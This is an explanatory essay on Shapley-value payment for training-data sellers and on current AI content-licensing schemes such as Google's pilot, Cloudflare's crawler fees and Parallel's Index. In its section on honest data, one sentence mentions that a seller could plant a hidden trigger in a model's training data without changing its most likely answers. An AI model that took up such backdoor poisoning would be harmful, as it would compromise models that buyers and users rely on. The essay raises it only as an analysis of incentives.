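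Fan and colleagues deal with sellers who can hide their costs, but assume that the marketplace knows what the model is worth to each buyer. They prove that if buyers can hide this value too, no rule can combine honesty, voluntary participation, payments that never exceed receipts, and the best possible choice of data. Agarwal and colleagues get buyers to bid honestly, but avoid the problem of hidden seller costs by assuming that sellers already have their data and have no concerns about privacy.

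### A fixed budget and sellers who can stay away

A platform may prefer not to ask about costs at all. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that announces a budget and a payment rule, after which each contributor decides whether to join. They compare two ways to divide a budget $B$ among a group $S$ of participants whose work has the value $v(S)$. One pays each participant its Shapley value as a fraction of $v(S)$, times $B$. The other uses marginal contributions to the full group:

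$$p_i(S)=B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

They assume that contributions overlap, so each adds less to a larger group. Even so, Shapley payments can leave the market without a stable outcome (a pure Nash equilibrium). Whoever is taking part, someone would rather join or leave. This surprised them because the Shapley value guarantees stability in many related games.

Marginal payments always allow a stable outcome. Seller $i$ wants to join if its payment would exceed its cost $c_i$, which one can rearrange as $v(S\cup\{i\})\,(1-c_i/B)>v(S)$. The same condition determines whether joining raises

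$$\Phi(S)=v(S)\prod_{j\in S}\Big(1-\frac{c_j}{B}\Big).$$

Every profitable decision to join or leave raises $\Phi$, and there are only finitely many groups, so the process must stop.

If no seller's cost exceeds a fraction $\lambda$ of the budget, the platform also gets at least $(1-\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$ of the value it could have bought if it had known the costs. That is 47% for $\lambda=0.1$, and close to half when every seller's cost is a small part of the budget. No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar bound for Shapley payments when participants learn from experience, so the result can still be good without a stable outcome.

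Marginal payments look better here than in a fixed pool. If A and B take part and C does not, A and B each earn nothing, because either can replace the other. One would then leave, and the other would collect the whole budget. The platform would get the same counts with only one firm bearing the cost, although the firm with the lower cost might not be the one that stays.

### Honest data and original data

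Sellers can also tamper with their data, for example by adding noise that makes other sellers' data less useful. To prevent this, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to a validation set that no seller has seen. If a seller duplicates its records, the model becomes overconfident, and the seller should expect a lower score.

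Sim and colleagues prove that each seller gets the highest expected pay by submitting honest data, provided that the other sellers are honest and everyone agrees on the statistical model. The result holds for the Shapley value and other semivalues. A seller's marginal contribution to a group is the group's score with the seller's data minus its score without them, and the seller's upload affects only the first score.

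The proof covers Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities directly from a specified model, but not ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that each seller has only one account. Accuracy would be a weaker score, because a seller could plant a hidden trigger in its data without changing the model's most likely answers. This is a problem for a marketplace whose buyers pay for accuracy.

The Shapley value can pay an honest seller more for duplicating data than for collecting something new. Suppose B hasn't started yet and can either count the same pedestrians as A or collect new data that adds 30 to the value of A's counts, as C's table does. B would get 35 for the duplicate counts. The new data would raise revenue from 90 to 120, but B would get only 15, half of the 30 it added. The new data would have to add 70 for B to earn 35. Marginal payments would give B nothing for the duplicate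 counts and 30 for the new data.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, find a similar bias in a market without a sharing rule, where a dominant AI company sets prices for creators' work. The company pays all creators too little to bring out their best efforts. It underpays the most original creators most because it prefers representative data, an effect they call the "originality penalty". Over time, a good model can make this worse, because creators rely on it and their work becomes more alike, which leaves the company with poorer training data.

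Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and divides the royalties by each creator's contribution to the total benefit. The weights used to divide the royalties are inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously, such as effort. They prove that this restores efficient incentives if the intermediary has full information, including how much effort each creator makes. They present it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy, since creators could misstate their effort just as data sellers can misstate their costs.

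## Can the contributions be measured well enough to pay on?

Even if every seller is honest, the marketplace still has to find $U$ before it can apply the Shapley formula. The four conditions determine how to divide the money once $U$ is known, but not how to find it. In the running example, $U$ came from a table.

### Choosing the utility function

To calculate $U(S)$, a marketplace must choose a learning algorithm, test data, a measure of performance and a way to convert performance into money. Different choices give different payments, and the Shapley value satisfies the four conditions whatever the marketplace chooses.

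How accuracy is converted into money matters a lot when a buyer needs a minimum level of quality. In a new example with two sellers, A and B, guessing is right half the time. A model trained on A's data is right 80% of the time, one trained on B's data 60%, and one trained on both 90%. These are gains of 30, 10 and 40 percentage points over guessing. The buyer pays 90 for the joint model, but its reasons can vary.

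| What the buyer pays for | A alone earns | B alone earns | Both earn | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point above 50%, at 2.25 a point | 67.5 | 22.5 | 90 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Any model that is right at least 85% of the time | 0 | 0 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Any model that is right at least 75% of the time | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

B receives 22.5, 45 or nothing for the same data. A marketplace that always divided the money in proportion to accuracy would pay B 22.5 in all three cases. With the 85% threshold, that breaks symmetry, because neither seller's data earn anything without the other's. With the 75% threshold, it breaks the null player property, because B's data never affect revenue. To satisfy both axioms, the marketplace would have to know what the buyer would pay at every level of accuracy, including levels the marketplace never delivers.

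Different measures of performance can also rank the same data differently. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) calculated the Shapley values of individual records in eight public datasets, once with accuracy as the utility function and once with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's alarms that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.95 on a breast-cancer dataset but −0.19 on data about Titanic passengers and −0.47 on credit data, where records ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other. The Banzhaf value was more consistent on seven of the eight datasets. These differences might affect a seller with thousands of records less than they affect a single record, but they need not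 cancel out, because accuracy and F1 differ systematically.

If a buyer can say how much weight it gives each of two measures, additivity makes each seller's payment easy to calculate. Suppose a chatbot developer cares about helpfulness and harmlessness, both expressed in money. A seller who would receive 40 if only helpfulness counted and 10 if only harmlessness did would receive 25 if each had a weight of one half.

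The shares also depend on the test data. Jia and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and digits altered to fool a classifier. As they put more altered digits into the test set, the altered training digits rose in value and the ordinary ones fell. Training images also lost value as the researchers added the kind of noise used to protect privacy, so a hospital that takes more care over its patients' privacy could earn less.

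If the learning algorithm could not use C's table of shops, C would become a null player, and the sellers in the running example would receive 30, 30 and 0. This dependence on the algorithm is a problem for marketplaces that save computation by using a stand-in for the buyer's model. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose pricing text for large language models by its effect on a logistic regression, a simple classifier. They assume that sources rank in a similar order for both models, and acknowledge that this needs testing on the target model. Their check compared the stand-in's rankings with a measure of usefulness that came from the same stand-in, so it is weak evidence of how sources would rank for a language model.

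Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that small, reasonable-looking changes to the utility function can shift values substantially, and that somebody can easily exploit this to move value from some data to others. They say whoever builds the model should have to justify the choice of utility function. A marketplace could publish its algorithm, test data and price schedule before any seller uploads anything. That would stop it from choosing a measure to suit a favoured seller, but the measure could still be wrong.

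### When data do harm

A seller's data can make a model worse. Suppose a model earns 90 when trained on A's data, nothing when trained on B's, and only 60 when trained on both, because B's labels are wrong. A adds 90 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 75. B adds 0 if it joins first and −30 if it joins second, so its value is −15.

Harmful data are common even in carefully prepared collections. Wang and colleagues valued a sample of the Pile, a curated public collection of text for training language models, and found that about 16% of the passages had negative values. A model trained without those passages reached the same test error in about 25% fewer steps. Some of the passages were low in quality, but others may have scored badly only because they were unlike the test text. A marketplace that charges for negative values could therefore fine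 some sellers for data that didn't suit a particular buyer.

Only charging B 15 satisfies all four conditions, but B would not join a market that might charge it. The marketplace could instead set negative payments to zero. The proposed Absolute Shapley Value goes further and drops the minus sign from every marginal contribution before averaging, so B is paid 15 even though it did damage.

| Treatment | A | B | Total (revenue is 60) | Group rationality | Additivity |
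|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the seller | 75 | −15 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Cut negative payments to zero | 75 | 0 | 75 | No | No |
| Cut to zero, then scale down | 60 | 0 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Absolute values | 75 | 15 | 90 | No | No |
| Absolute values, then scale down | 50 | 10 | 60 | Yes | No |

Every row satisfies symmetry and the null player property. Cutting negative values to zero breaks additivity because a loss in one sale no longer offsets a gain in another. If B's value were −15 in this sale and 15 in the next, B would receive 15 if the sales were settled separately and nothing if they were settled together. Scaling restores the total but cannot restore additivity, since by Shapley's theorem a rule with all four properties would have to charge B 15 for this sale.

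Paying on absolute values also creates a bad incentive. A seller with a useless file earns nothing, but it gets paid if it corrupts the file enough to damage the model. Setting negative values to zero avoids this, and seems the more sensible of the two for a marketplace that cannot charge sellers.

The marketplace could also leave B out, since the model earns 90 without it. This amounts to redefining $U(S)$ as the most that any subset of $S$ could earn. Adding data then never lowers $U$, no seller has a negative value, and A receives 90 and B receives 0. All four conditions hold for the new utility function, but the marketplace now also has to find the best subset of every coalition.

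Xu and colleagues avoid negative prices in another way. They rescale the sources' Shapley values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then combine them with three other scores, giving the Shapley part a weight of 20%. The final score raises a basic price per token, a token being a short piece of text. In the running example, values of 35, 35 and 20 would become 1, 1 and 0, so C's Shapley score would be the same as if its table were worthless. A useless source would still collect the basic price, which violates the null player property. Two equally useful sources of different lengths would receive different amounts, which violates symmetry. The prices take some account of contribution, but the uniqueness theorem does not justify them.

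### What sampling can guarantee

Computing the exact Shapley value requires $U$ for every coalition. Ten sellers have 1,024 coalitions, including the empty one, and twenty have about a million. For 1,000 sellers, the number of coalitions has 302 digits.

The standard shortcut is *permutation sampling*, in which the marketplace averages each seller's contributions over a random selection of the joining orders instead of all of them. Jia and colleagues state that, with $n$ sellers, the number of orders it needs is

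$$m=\frac{2r^2n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $r$ is the range of $U$, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error over all sellers together, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared errors. The formula follows from asking each seller's average to be within $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ of the truth, and applying a standard bound on how far an average of random draws can stray.

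For ten sellers, with $r=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 12,000 orders. Each order passes through ten coalitions, which makes 120,000 evaluations unless the marketplace stores its earlier results. Sampling makes no sense here, because training all 1,024 models once would give the exact answer. For 1,000 sellers, the formula gives about 2.1 million orders and 2.1 billion evaluations, which is huge but possible for a model that needs very little compute.

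However, that guarantee is too weak for payments. Suppose 1,000 sellers have equal values that add up to 1, so each should get 0.001. Paying them all nothing would give an error of 0.032 by this measure, well within the allowed 0.1. To guarantee that each payment is within a tenth of the average, the marketplace would need about 2 billion orders. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually smaller, but sellers learn very little from $\varepsilon$ unless the marketplace compares it to the payments.

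Sampling error also affects whether the payments meet the conditions. Group rationality holds in every order, and so does the null player property, as long as training on the same data always gives the same score. Additivity holds if the marketplace uses the same orders for every sale. Symmetry holds only on average. In the running example, A and B should both receive 35, but after 100 random orders the difference between their payments has a standard deviation of about 7, or 7,000 dollars, and both sellers would find it hard to accept such a difference as chance.

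Jia and colleagues reduce the computation with an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory tests pooled samples instead of testing each person. They train on random groups of sellers and use each result to estimate the differences between all pairs of sellers at once. They then look for payments that fit these differences and add up to $U(N)$. The number of evaluations grows roughly as $n(\log n)^2$, compared with $n^2\log n$ for permutation sampling. Some learning algorithms can also update a model when new data arrive, in which case evaluating a whole order of sellers takes about as much computation as one training run.

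### Changing the game to make it cheaper

Other methods reduce computation far more by calculating the Shapley value of a different game. A nearest-neighbour model answers a question by copying the answers of the most similar training records, so it needs no training. Jia, Dao and colleagues' 2019 paper on such models showed how to calculate exact Shapley values by sorting the records by distance from the test question and working inwards from the farthest.

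Suppose the model copies the label of the closest record, and there are three records. The closest has the right label, the next has the wrong one and the farthest has the right one. The farthest record helps only if it joins first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its value is 1/3. The middle record hurts only if it joins after the farthest and before the closest, which happens in a sixth of the orders, so its value is −1/6. The closest record gets the remaining 5/6.

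All four conditions hold exactly in this game, where the players are records and the model is nearest-neighbour. In the sale, the players may be sellers who each own several records, and the model may be of another kind. Suppose one seller owns the middle and farthest records. Together they give the wrong answer, and they add nothing to the closest record, so the seller is a null player and should get nothing. Adding up the values of its two records would give it 1/6. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how closely such quick-to-compute models approximate the learning algorithms they stand in for.

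Wang and colleagues' own method, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids this problem by dividing up the change in test error at each step of the buyer's own training run. Each step uses a small batch of text, and to a first approximation the credit for an example $z$ in the batch at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z^{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z),$$

where $w_t$ is the model at that step, $\eta_t$ is the size of the step and $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the error on an example rises fastest. An example earns credit if correcting the model's error on it also corrects the error on the test text. The calculation reuses numbers that training already produces, so it adds almost no time.

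This version ignores overlap within a batch, so each of two identical passages gets credit as if the other were absent. A second-order version accounts for overlap and takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Wang and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In estimating the effect of a single training step, the first version had errors below 10% and the second below 4%. They also rewrote a training article about a musician in several ways and used the rewrites as test text. Even when a rewrite shared only the topic, the original article ranked around 145th of some 320,000 passages by estimated contribution. They take this as an argument for paying royalties even when a model's output does not resemble its sources.

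In-Run Data Shapley satisfies the four conditions for its own utility function, and the credits add up to the total reduction in test error, apart from approximation error. But at step 5,000, for example, that function starts from a model that everyone's data have already shaped, so it does not measure what a coalition could earn by itself. If A's counts enter training early and B's identical counts enter late, B may earn less because the model has already learned from A's. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested on mathematical text. General web pages helped in the first steps, then their value became negative and settled near zero. Payments would therefore depend on the order in which the developer feeds in the data, and could violate symmetry in the ordinary game.

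The method also needs the test text before training starts. Its fast calculation assumes a simpler training procedure than the ones developers commonly use, so Wang and colleagues treat the simpler procedure as a stand-in for those.

In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) still retrain the model, but for each test question they consider only the training records that the model's structure connects to it, such as its nearest neighbours or the records that reach the same part of a decision tree. They calculate Shapley values among those records and give every other record zero for that question. The same small groups of records come up for many questions, so the method trains on each group once and reuses the result.

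For a nearest-neighbour model on handwritten digits, the method cut the number of trainings from 1,126 million to 0.9 million, and with 10,000 training records it finished in under two minutes. For a neural network on graph data, it cut trainings from 28.2 million to 1.7 million. Yang and colleagues prove that the error in a record's value is at most half the total influence of the records left out, because each omitted record joins before the one being valued in half of the orders.

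Symmetry, the null player property and additivity hold in the smaller game. Group rationality holds only for the revenue this game captures, so any revenue due to the excluded records stays undistributed. Across four kinds of model, none of them a language model, the local values had correlations of between 0.516 and 0.839 with estimates of the ordinary Shapley values. Even after the best rescaling, the local values leave about 30% to 73% of the variation in those estimates unexplained. This agreement may be enough for choosing training data, where the local values often did better than the ordinary ones, but it is a weak basis for payment.

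| Method | Game it calculates | Group rationality | Symmetry | Null player property | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | The original one, approximately | Yes | On average | Yes | Yes, with the same orders |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | Records in a nearest-neighbour model | In that game | In that game | In that game | In that game |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Steps of one training run | In that game | In that game | In that game | In that game |
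| Local Shapley | Records relevant to each question | Only for the revenue it captures | In that game | In that game | Yes |

### How much a payment can vary

A payment can be uncertain even if the marketplace calculates it exactly. In the example from *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, each hospital provides a random batch of 500 patient records at a time, because privacy rules and licences limit access. A different batch would give a different model and different payments. A hospital's average payment over many batches reflects the quality of its records, and the variance measures how widely its payments for single batches spread around that average.

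*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* measures how much sellers' values vary, using data on white wines split among ten sellers by alcohol content. $U$ is a score of at most 1 for predicting the wines' quality, so the average payment is at most 0.1. The results imply that a payment based on one batch of 60 records per seller has a standard deviation of about 0.027, more than a quarter of the average payment. Sampling more orders of the sellers reduces this only a little, since most of the variation comes from which records each seller sent. Averaging over 200 batches instead of 10 cut the variance of the estimated value by 94%.

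Fresh batches use up the access that the hospitals wanted to limit. The marketplace can instead collect one larger pool from each seller and draw repeated batches from it. With a cap of 2,500 records, this reduced the variance to a tenth or less of what four fresh batches gave. The payments still depend on which records went into the pool, however often the marketplace reuses it.

Random variation in training also makes contributions harder to measure. Wang and Jia chose the Banzhaf value because its rankings resist this noise. They considered measuring how much the values themselves change, but decided against it because different semivalues sum to different totals, which makes the comparison unfair. Their result therefore doesn't guarantee that the size of a payment would be stable.

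Payments also become harder to estimate as a market grows. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* follows one seller while other sellers, drawn from the same population, join the market. It assumes that $U$ depends smoothly on the mix of data in the pool. When a seller joins $k$ others, it changes the mix by roughly one part in $k$, and averaging over all pool sizes gives

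$$\phi_i\approx\frac{m_i}{\bar m}\,c_i\,\frac1n\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\Big).$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of records the seller holds, $\bar m$ is the average number, and $c_i$ measures how far the seller's data move the mix in a direction the buyer values. For a seller of average size, the factor multiplying $c_i$ is 0.283 with 10 sellers, 0.052 with 100 and 0.0075 with 1,000.

As the number of sellers grows, the estimation error has to shrink faster than each seller's payment. Under the paper's bound for permutation sampling, the number of sampled orders must grow faster than $n^2/(\log n)^2$ for $n$ sellers, so a market that grows from 100 sellers to 1,000 needs at least 44 times as many orders. In a simulation with up to 3,500 sellers, the error fell faster than expected from this bound, because most sellers join large pools, where contributions vary little.

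The formula can give negative Shapley values to sellers whose data are sound, which is awkward for payments. Weighted by dataset size, the $c_i$ average out to zero over the population, so if some sellers improve the mix, others must worsen it. In a large enough market, the sellers who worsen it have negative values. This happens because only the mix matters in the model, not the amount of data. In a real market, extra data usually help to some extent, so the effect should be weaker.

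Jia and colleagues suggest that with some learning algorithms the marketplace could skip the calculation and pay everyone equally. An algorithm is *stable* if removing one record from a training set of size $|S|$ changes the model's error on any example by at most $C/|S|$, for some constant $C$. They prove that the Shapley values of any two of $n$ records then differ by at most

$$2C\,\frac{1+\log(n-1)}{n-1},$$

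which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Equal division is therefore close to the Shapley value, and it costs nothing to compute.

It is close only in absolute terms, though. With $C=1$, 1,000 records and a total value of 1, the formula allows a gap of 0.016 between two records, about 16 times the average payment of 0.001. With a million records, the allowed gap is 30 times the average. The theorem does not rule out large relative differences between sellers, and sellers would argue about those.

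In practice the values may be more equal than the bound requires. When Jia and colleagues valued 1,000 handwritten digits, most values lay close to the average and only a few stood out. They also tried regularising a regression model more strongly, which makes it respond less to individual records. The values became more equal until the regularisation was so strong that the model fitted badly, and then the values spread out again. The marketplace usually chooses the strength of regularisation, so it also influences how equally the sellers share the money.

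## Is anyone paid this way?

No marketplace appears to pay sellers of training data by Shapley value yet. Computer scientists have published designs for such marketplaces and tested them on public datasets with simulated buyers. One company, Parallel Web Systems, announced in May 2026 that it would pay by estimated Shapley value, but for web pages that AI agents read while they work, not for data that train a model. AI companies already pay news publishers in other ways, none of them based on a published Shapley calculation.

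### Marketplaces that sell one dataset at a time

Commercial data marketplaces have existed for years. *A Survey on Data Markets* lists AWS Data Exchange, Dawex and Snowflake, among others. *Dealer*, a 2021 paper by Liu, Lou and colleagues, sorts data marketplaces by what they sell. Dawex and Bloomberg sell datasets that buyers can use directly, and Google's BigQuery charges for each query. Markets that sell trained models were still recent proposals at the time.

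If a buyer pays one seller for one dataset, the marketplace has nothing to divide except its own commission. Revenue has to be divided among sellers when a query combines two owners' tables and, on a larger scale, when a model is trained on many sellers' data. According to the survey's short history of the field, markets for models began in research papers, with the first design by Chen and colleagues and the first to cover sellers, brokers and buyers together by Liu and colleagues. Few businesses seem to face the problem that the Shapley value solves, which is probably one reason it has stayed in papers.

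### Dealer: the Shapley value times a privacy factor

In Dealer, the players are data owners, and $U(S)$ is the usefulness of the data held by the owners in $S$ for a task such as training a model. Liu and colleagues leave the exact measure open. A broker collects the data, estimates each owner's Shapley value by sampling orders in which the owners could join, and trains several versions of a model.

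The versions differ in how much noise the broker adds to protect the owners. Dealer measures protection by differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a model can change when one training record changes. A larger value of its parameter $\varepsilon$ means weaker protection. For a version with parameter $\varepsilon$, owner $i$ asks for

$$c_i(\varepsilon)=b_i\,e^{\rho_i\varepsilon},$$

where $b_i$ is a base price proportional to the owner's Shapley value and $\rho_i$ is a "privacy sensitivity" that varies from owner to owner. The broker surveys possible buyers, sets the prices that bring in the most revenue, and chooses owners whose requests fit within it. It then distributes all the revenue, so that every chosen owner gets the same multiple of its request.

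Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, A and C have a sensitivity of ½, and B has a sensitivity of 1. If the base prices are low enough for all three to take part, A, B and C receive 27.9, 46.1 and 16.0 of the 90, instead of 35, 35 and 20.

The requests $c_i(\varepsilon)$ satisfy the null player property and additivity, because each is a fixed multiple of a Shapley value. Liu and colleagues write that the other two axioms hold as well, but symmetry fails when two owners differ in sensitivity. Here B asks for 65% more than A for data with the same effect. The requests also need not add up to the revenue, so group rationality can fail. Dividing the revenue in proportion to the requests restores group rationality but breaks additivity. If the second buyer pays 30 for C's table under the same privacy terms, C gets 46.0 from two separate accounts and 42.0 from a joint one.

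Dealer departs from symmetry so that a patient who worries more about exposure gets more money, which the Shapley value alone would not allow. But this gives owners a reason to exaggerate their worries, and Dealer assumes that everyone is honest. The design's only check on exaggeration is that the broker may leave out an owner who asks for too much.

The broker's choice of owners is harder to defend. The broker maximizes the sum of their Shapley values, which Liu and colleagues call *Shapley coverage*, assuming that higher coverage generally means a better model. This can select the worse pool, since A and B cover 78% of the total value and A and C only 61%, but A and C would earn more. The broker also bases payments on Shapley values computed for the full set of owners, even when the model uses data from only some of them. If the broker trained on A's and C's data alone and both had the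 same sensitivity, A would get 57.3 and C 32.7, whereas their Shapley values in a game between just the two are 75 and 15.

Liu and colleagues tested their pricing and selection algorithms in experiments. With 100 simulated buyers, their main pricing method raised at least 3% more revenue than the alternatives. They also trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, on records from a chess dataset of 3,196. Their selection methods picked about 800 of the 3,000 training records, and models trained on those were more accurate than models trained on all 3,000.

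This is good evidence that some records matter more than others, but we can learn little from it about payment. Liu and colleagues ranked the records by the absolute size of their Shapley values, so a record that damaged the model counted as much as one that improved it by the same amount. Accuracy also depended mainly on the amount of privacy noise. The experiments involved no sales, and no owner had the chance to refuse.

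### A royalty for copyright owners

Jiachen Wang, Zhun Deng, Hiroaki Chiba-Okabe, Boaz Barak and Weijie Su proposed in 2024 that AI developers pay copyright owners a *Shapley royalty share*. The players are the owners of works in the training data, and each game concerns a single output, such as one generated picture. The utility of a group of owners is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on their works would produce that output. An owner's share of the royalty is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' Shapley values.

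Suppose that adding P's paintings to a model's training data makes a certain picture 100 times as likely, adding Q's makes it 10 times as likely, and adding both makes it 1,000 times as likely. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the gains are 2, 1 and 3, so P gets two thirds of the royalty and Q one third. Without the logarithm, the gains would be 99, 9 and 999, and the shares would be about 54.5% and 45.5%. The logarithm is also convenient for text because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive words, so additivity lets the developer calculate shares word by word.

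In experiments with generated artwork, the method picked out the owners whose works were most relevant to the picture. That supports it as a measure of influence on an output, but not of revenue, since a customer won't necessarily pay twice as much for a picture because its log-probability rose twice as far. The shares always add up to 100%, however little the owners' works mattered, so the parties have to settle separately how much of the developer's revenue goes into royalties.

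### Index, a product that uses the name

Parallel, founded by Twitter's former chief executive Parag Agrawal, sells web-access tools to companies that build AI agents. On 19 May 2026 it launched Index, a platform that shows site owners how agents use their pages and offers to pay them. Parallel (2026) says it calculates the pay by estimating each source's Shapley value, which it describes as the source's marginal contribution to an agent's work while the agent is doing the task. According to Fortune, the launch partners include The Atlantic, the press-release distributor PR Newswire, the data company PitchBook and Fortune itself.

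The players are the sources an agent uses for one task, and the amount to divide is the value of that task. A publisher whose articles helped train the underlying model gets nothing unless the agent also uses its pages. This is easier to calculate in one respect than a division among training-data sellers, because Parallel can rerun the agent without a page instead of training a new model. But Fortune reports that agents can draw on dozens or hundreds of sources, which is too many to try every combination, so Parallel has to estimate.

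Parallel's announcement includes no formula, utility function or payout figure, and none seems to have come out since. Its brief description fits leave-one-out as well as the Shapley value, since both use marginal contributions. Suppose A and B are news sites with the same report, C is a database that is useful only alongside it, and the finished task is worth 90 cents. With the coalition values of the running example, the Shapley value pays A, B and C 35, 35 and 20 cents, while leave-one-out pays C 30 cents and the news sites nothing. Parallel's promise of more money for content that is "hard to replace" fits both rules, since an exclusive report would earn more than a duplicated one under either.

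It is also unclear what sum Parallel divides. A company statement in MarTech Series ties the pay to the value of the agent's work and each source's contribution to it. Fortune, which discloses that it is a member, describes the programme as sharing ad revenue when agents use a publication's content. These sums could differ greatly, since an agent's research may be worth thousands of dollars to a law firm and bring in no advertising revenue. Fortune's article, published on launch day, says only that Parallel "intends to pay" based on its estimates.

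Site owners can see which queries their content answers, how often agents refer to it and how unique its contribution is. That is enough to check very little of what the Shapley value promises:

| Condition | What a publisher would have to know | Can it find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Group rationality | The sum that Parallel divides for a task, and the payments to all the sources | Not from its own payments |
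| Symmetry | What another site earned for pages with the same effect | Only if the two sites compare payments |
| Null player property | Whether its page changed the result | Only when the agent never used the page |
| Additivity | Its pay for each task, and what the same method would pay for several tasks together | Only with an itemized statement and the formula |

Symmetry is the easiest axiom to test. Two sites that publish the same press release could compare their earnings for the same queries, though a difference might only mean that the agent found one site first. Copies like these can also be used to manipulate payments, and Parallel has not explained how it treats them. To check the payments properly, an outside auditor would need the utility function and a way to rerun tasks with some sources removed.

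### Contracts and crawler fees

*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a guide from Prebid, the organization behind widely used open-source software for ad auctions. The guide covers how AI companies pay for content. An AI company can sign a contract with a publisher, pay for each page its crawler fetches, pay for each permitted use, such as a summary, or share part of its revenue.

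The largest known sums come from contracts. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth more than 250 million dollars over five years. When two companies bargain over a flat fee, nobody has to measure a contribution. Each publisher also signs separately, so there is no common payment to divide. But such deals go mostly to the largest groups. Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing* describes a move in recent deals from training to grounding, in which a model looks up web pages to answer a question. Data-market researchers designed their rules for training, so this move takes the deals further from what those rules cover.

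Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is testing a charge for each page that an AI crawler fetches. The publisher sets the price, which must be at least $0.001. Publishers can match every charge to a request in their own server logs, which they can't do under contribution-based schemes. But a crawler that keeps a copy of the page pays only once, however many answers later use that copy. Rijo calculates that a million fetches at the minimum price bring in $1,000, before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share.

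### Google's pay for contribution

Google's "AI contribution pilot" sounds closer to the Shapley value. It pays publishers whose content "significantly" contributes to the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search features, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Participants see a monthly figure but not how Google calculates it. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

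The publishers' earnings vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, recounts The Information's findings. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, a later one has received $50,000 to $60,000 so far, and several small sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Sites on niche subjects such as anime and gaming tend to earn more. This could be because Google pays more for content that is hard to replace, or because people ask Gemini many questions about those subjects.

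Google's help pages disclose one rule, which is that a page earns money only if it contributes significantly while the model is generating its answer. Pages that only confirm facts, or that Google links to afterwards, earn nothing.

Google's rule can conflict with symmetry. If A's and B's reports are equally good and the model writes from A's and confirms the facts with B's, the rule pays only A. Under the Shapley value, A and B would get equal payments, because either report could have been used for either purpose. Anagnostides and colleagues, most of whom list Google Research as their affiliation, compared Shapley payments with payments based on marginal contribution to the full group. But publishers cannot tell whether the pilot resembles either rule.

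Several larger publishers have stayed out, hoping for a better offer. In terms of the core, they expect to earn more outside the coalition than in it.

Apple may also be sharing revenue with publishers to improve Siri's AI news answers, according to a report by The Information from around the start of December, listed in White (2026), *Google rolls out AI search click data to publishers*.

### Yahoo's collective licence

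In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), known until then as the RSL Collective. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the ILC as a nonprofit led by publishers, and *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands are taking part. According to the Reuters Institute, such organizations are appealing because a few AI developers would otherwise have to sign hundreds of thousands of separate deals.

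Yahoo pays one fee for its AI search engine, Scout, to use the whole collection. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the fee depends on "demand-side revenue" and that ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds declined to reveal the amount. The collective keeps a percentage to cover its expenses. WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) compares the arrangement to ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters.

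Here, as in a data market, there is a single payment to divide among many sellers, and the collective divides it by use. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes Guaglione's article, which explains that the allocation takes into account how much content an AI product uses, whether it retrieves, displays or grounds an answer in the content, and whether it credits the publisher. Checking a fact against a page might earn less than displaying detailed election results with credit to the Associated Press.

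| Scheme | What determines a publisher's pay | Published Shapley calculation? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-fee contract | Bargaining | None |
| Cloudflare's crawler fee | Pages fetched, times the publisher's price | None |
| Google's pilot | Google's judgement of a significant contribution | None |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Amount and kind of use, and credit | None |
| Index | Estimated Shapley value, according to Parallel | Named, but no method published |

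Payment by use requires only a record of what the AI product did, not an estimate of what it would have done with fewer sources. Making that estimate accounts for most of the work and uncertainty in calculating the Shapley value.

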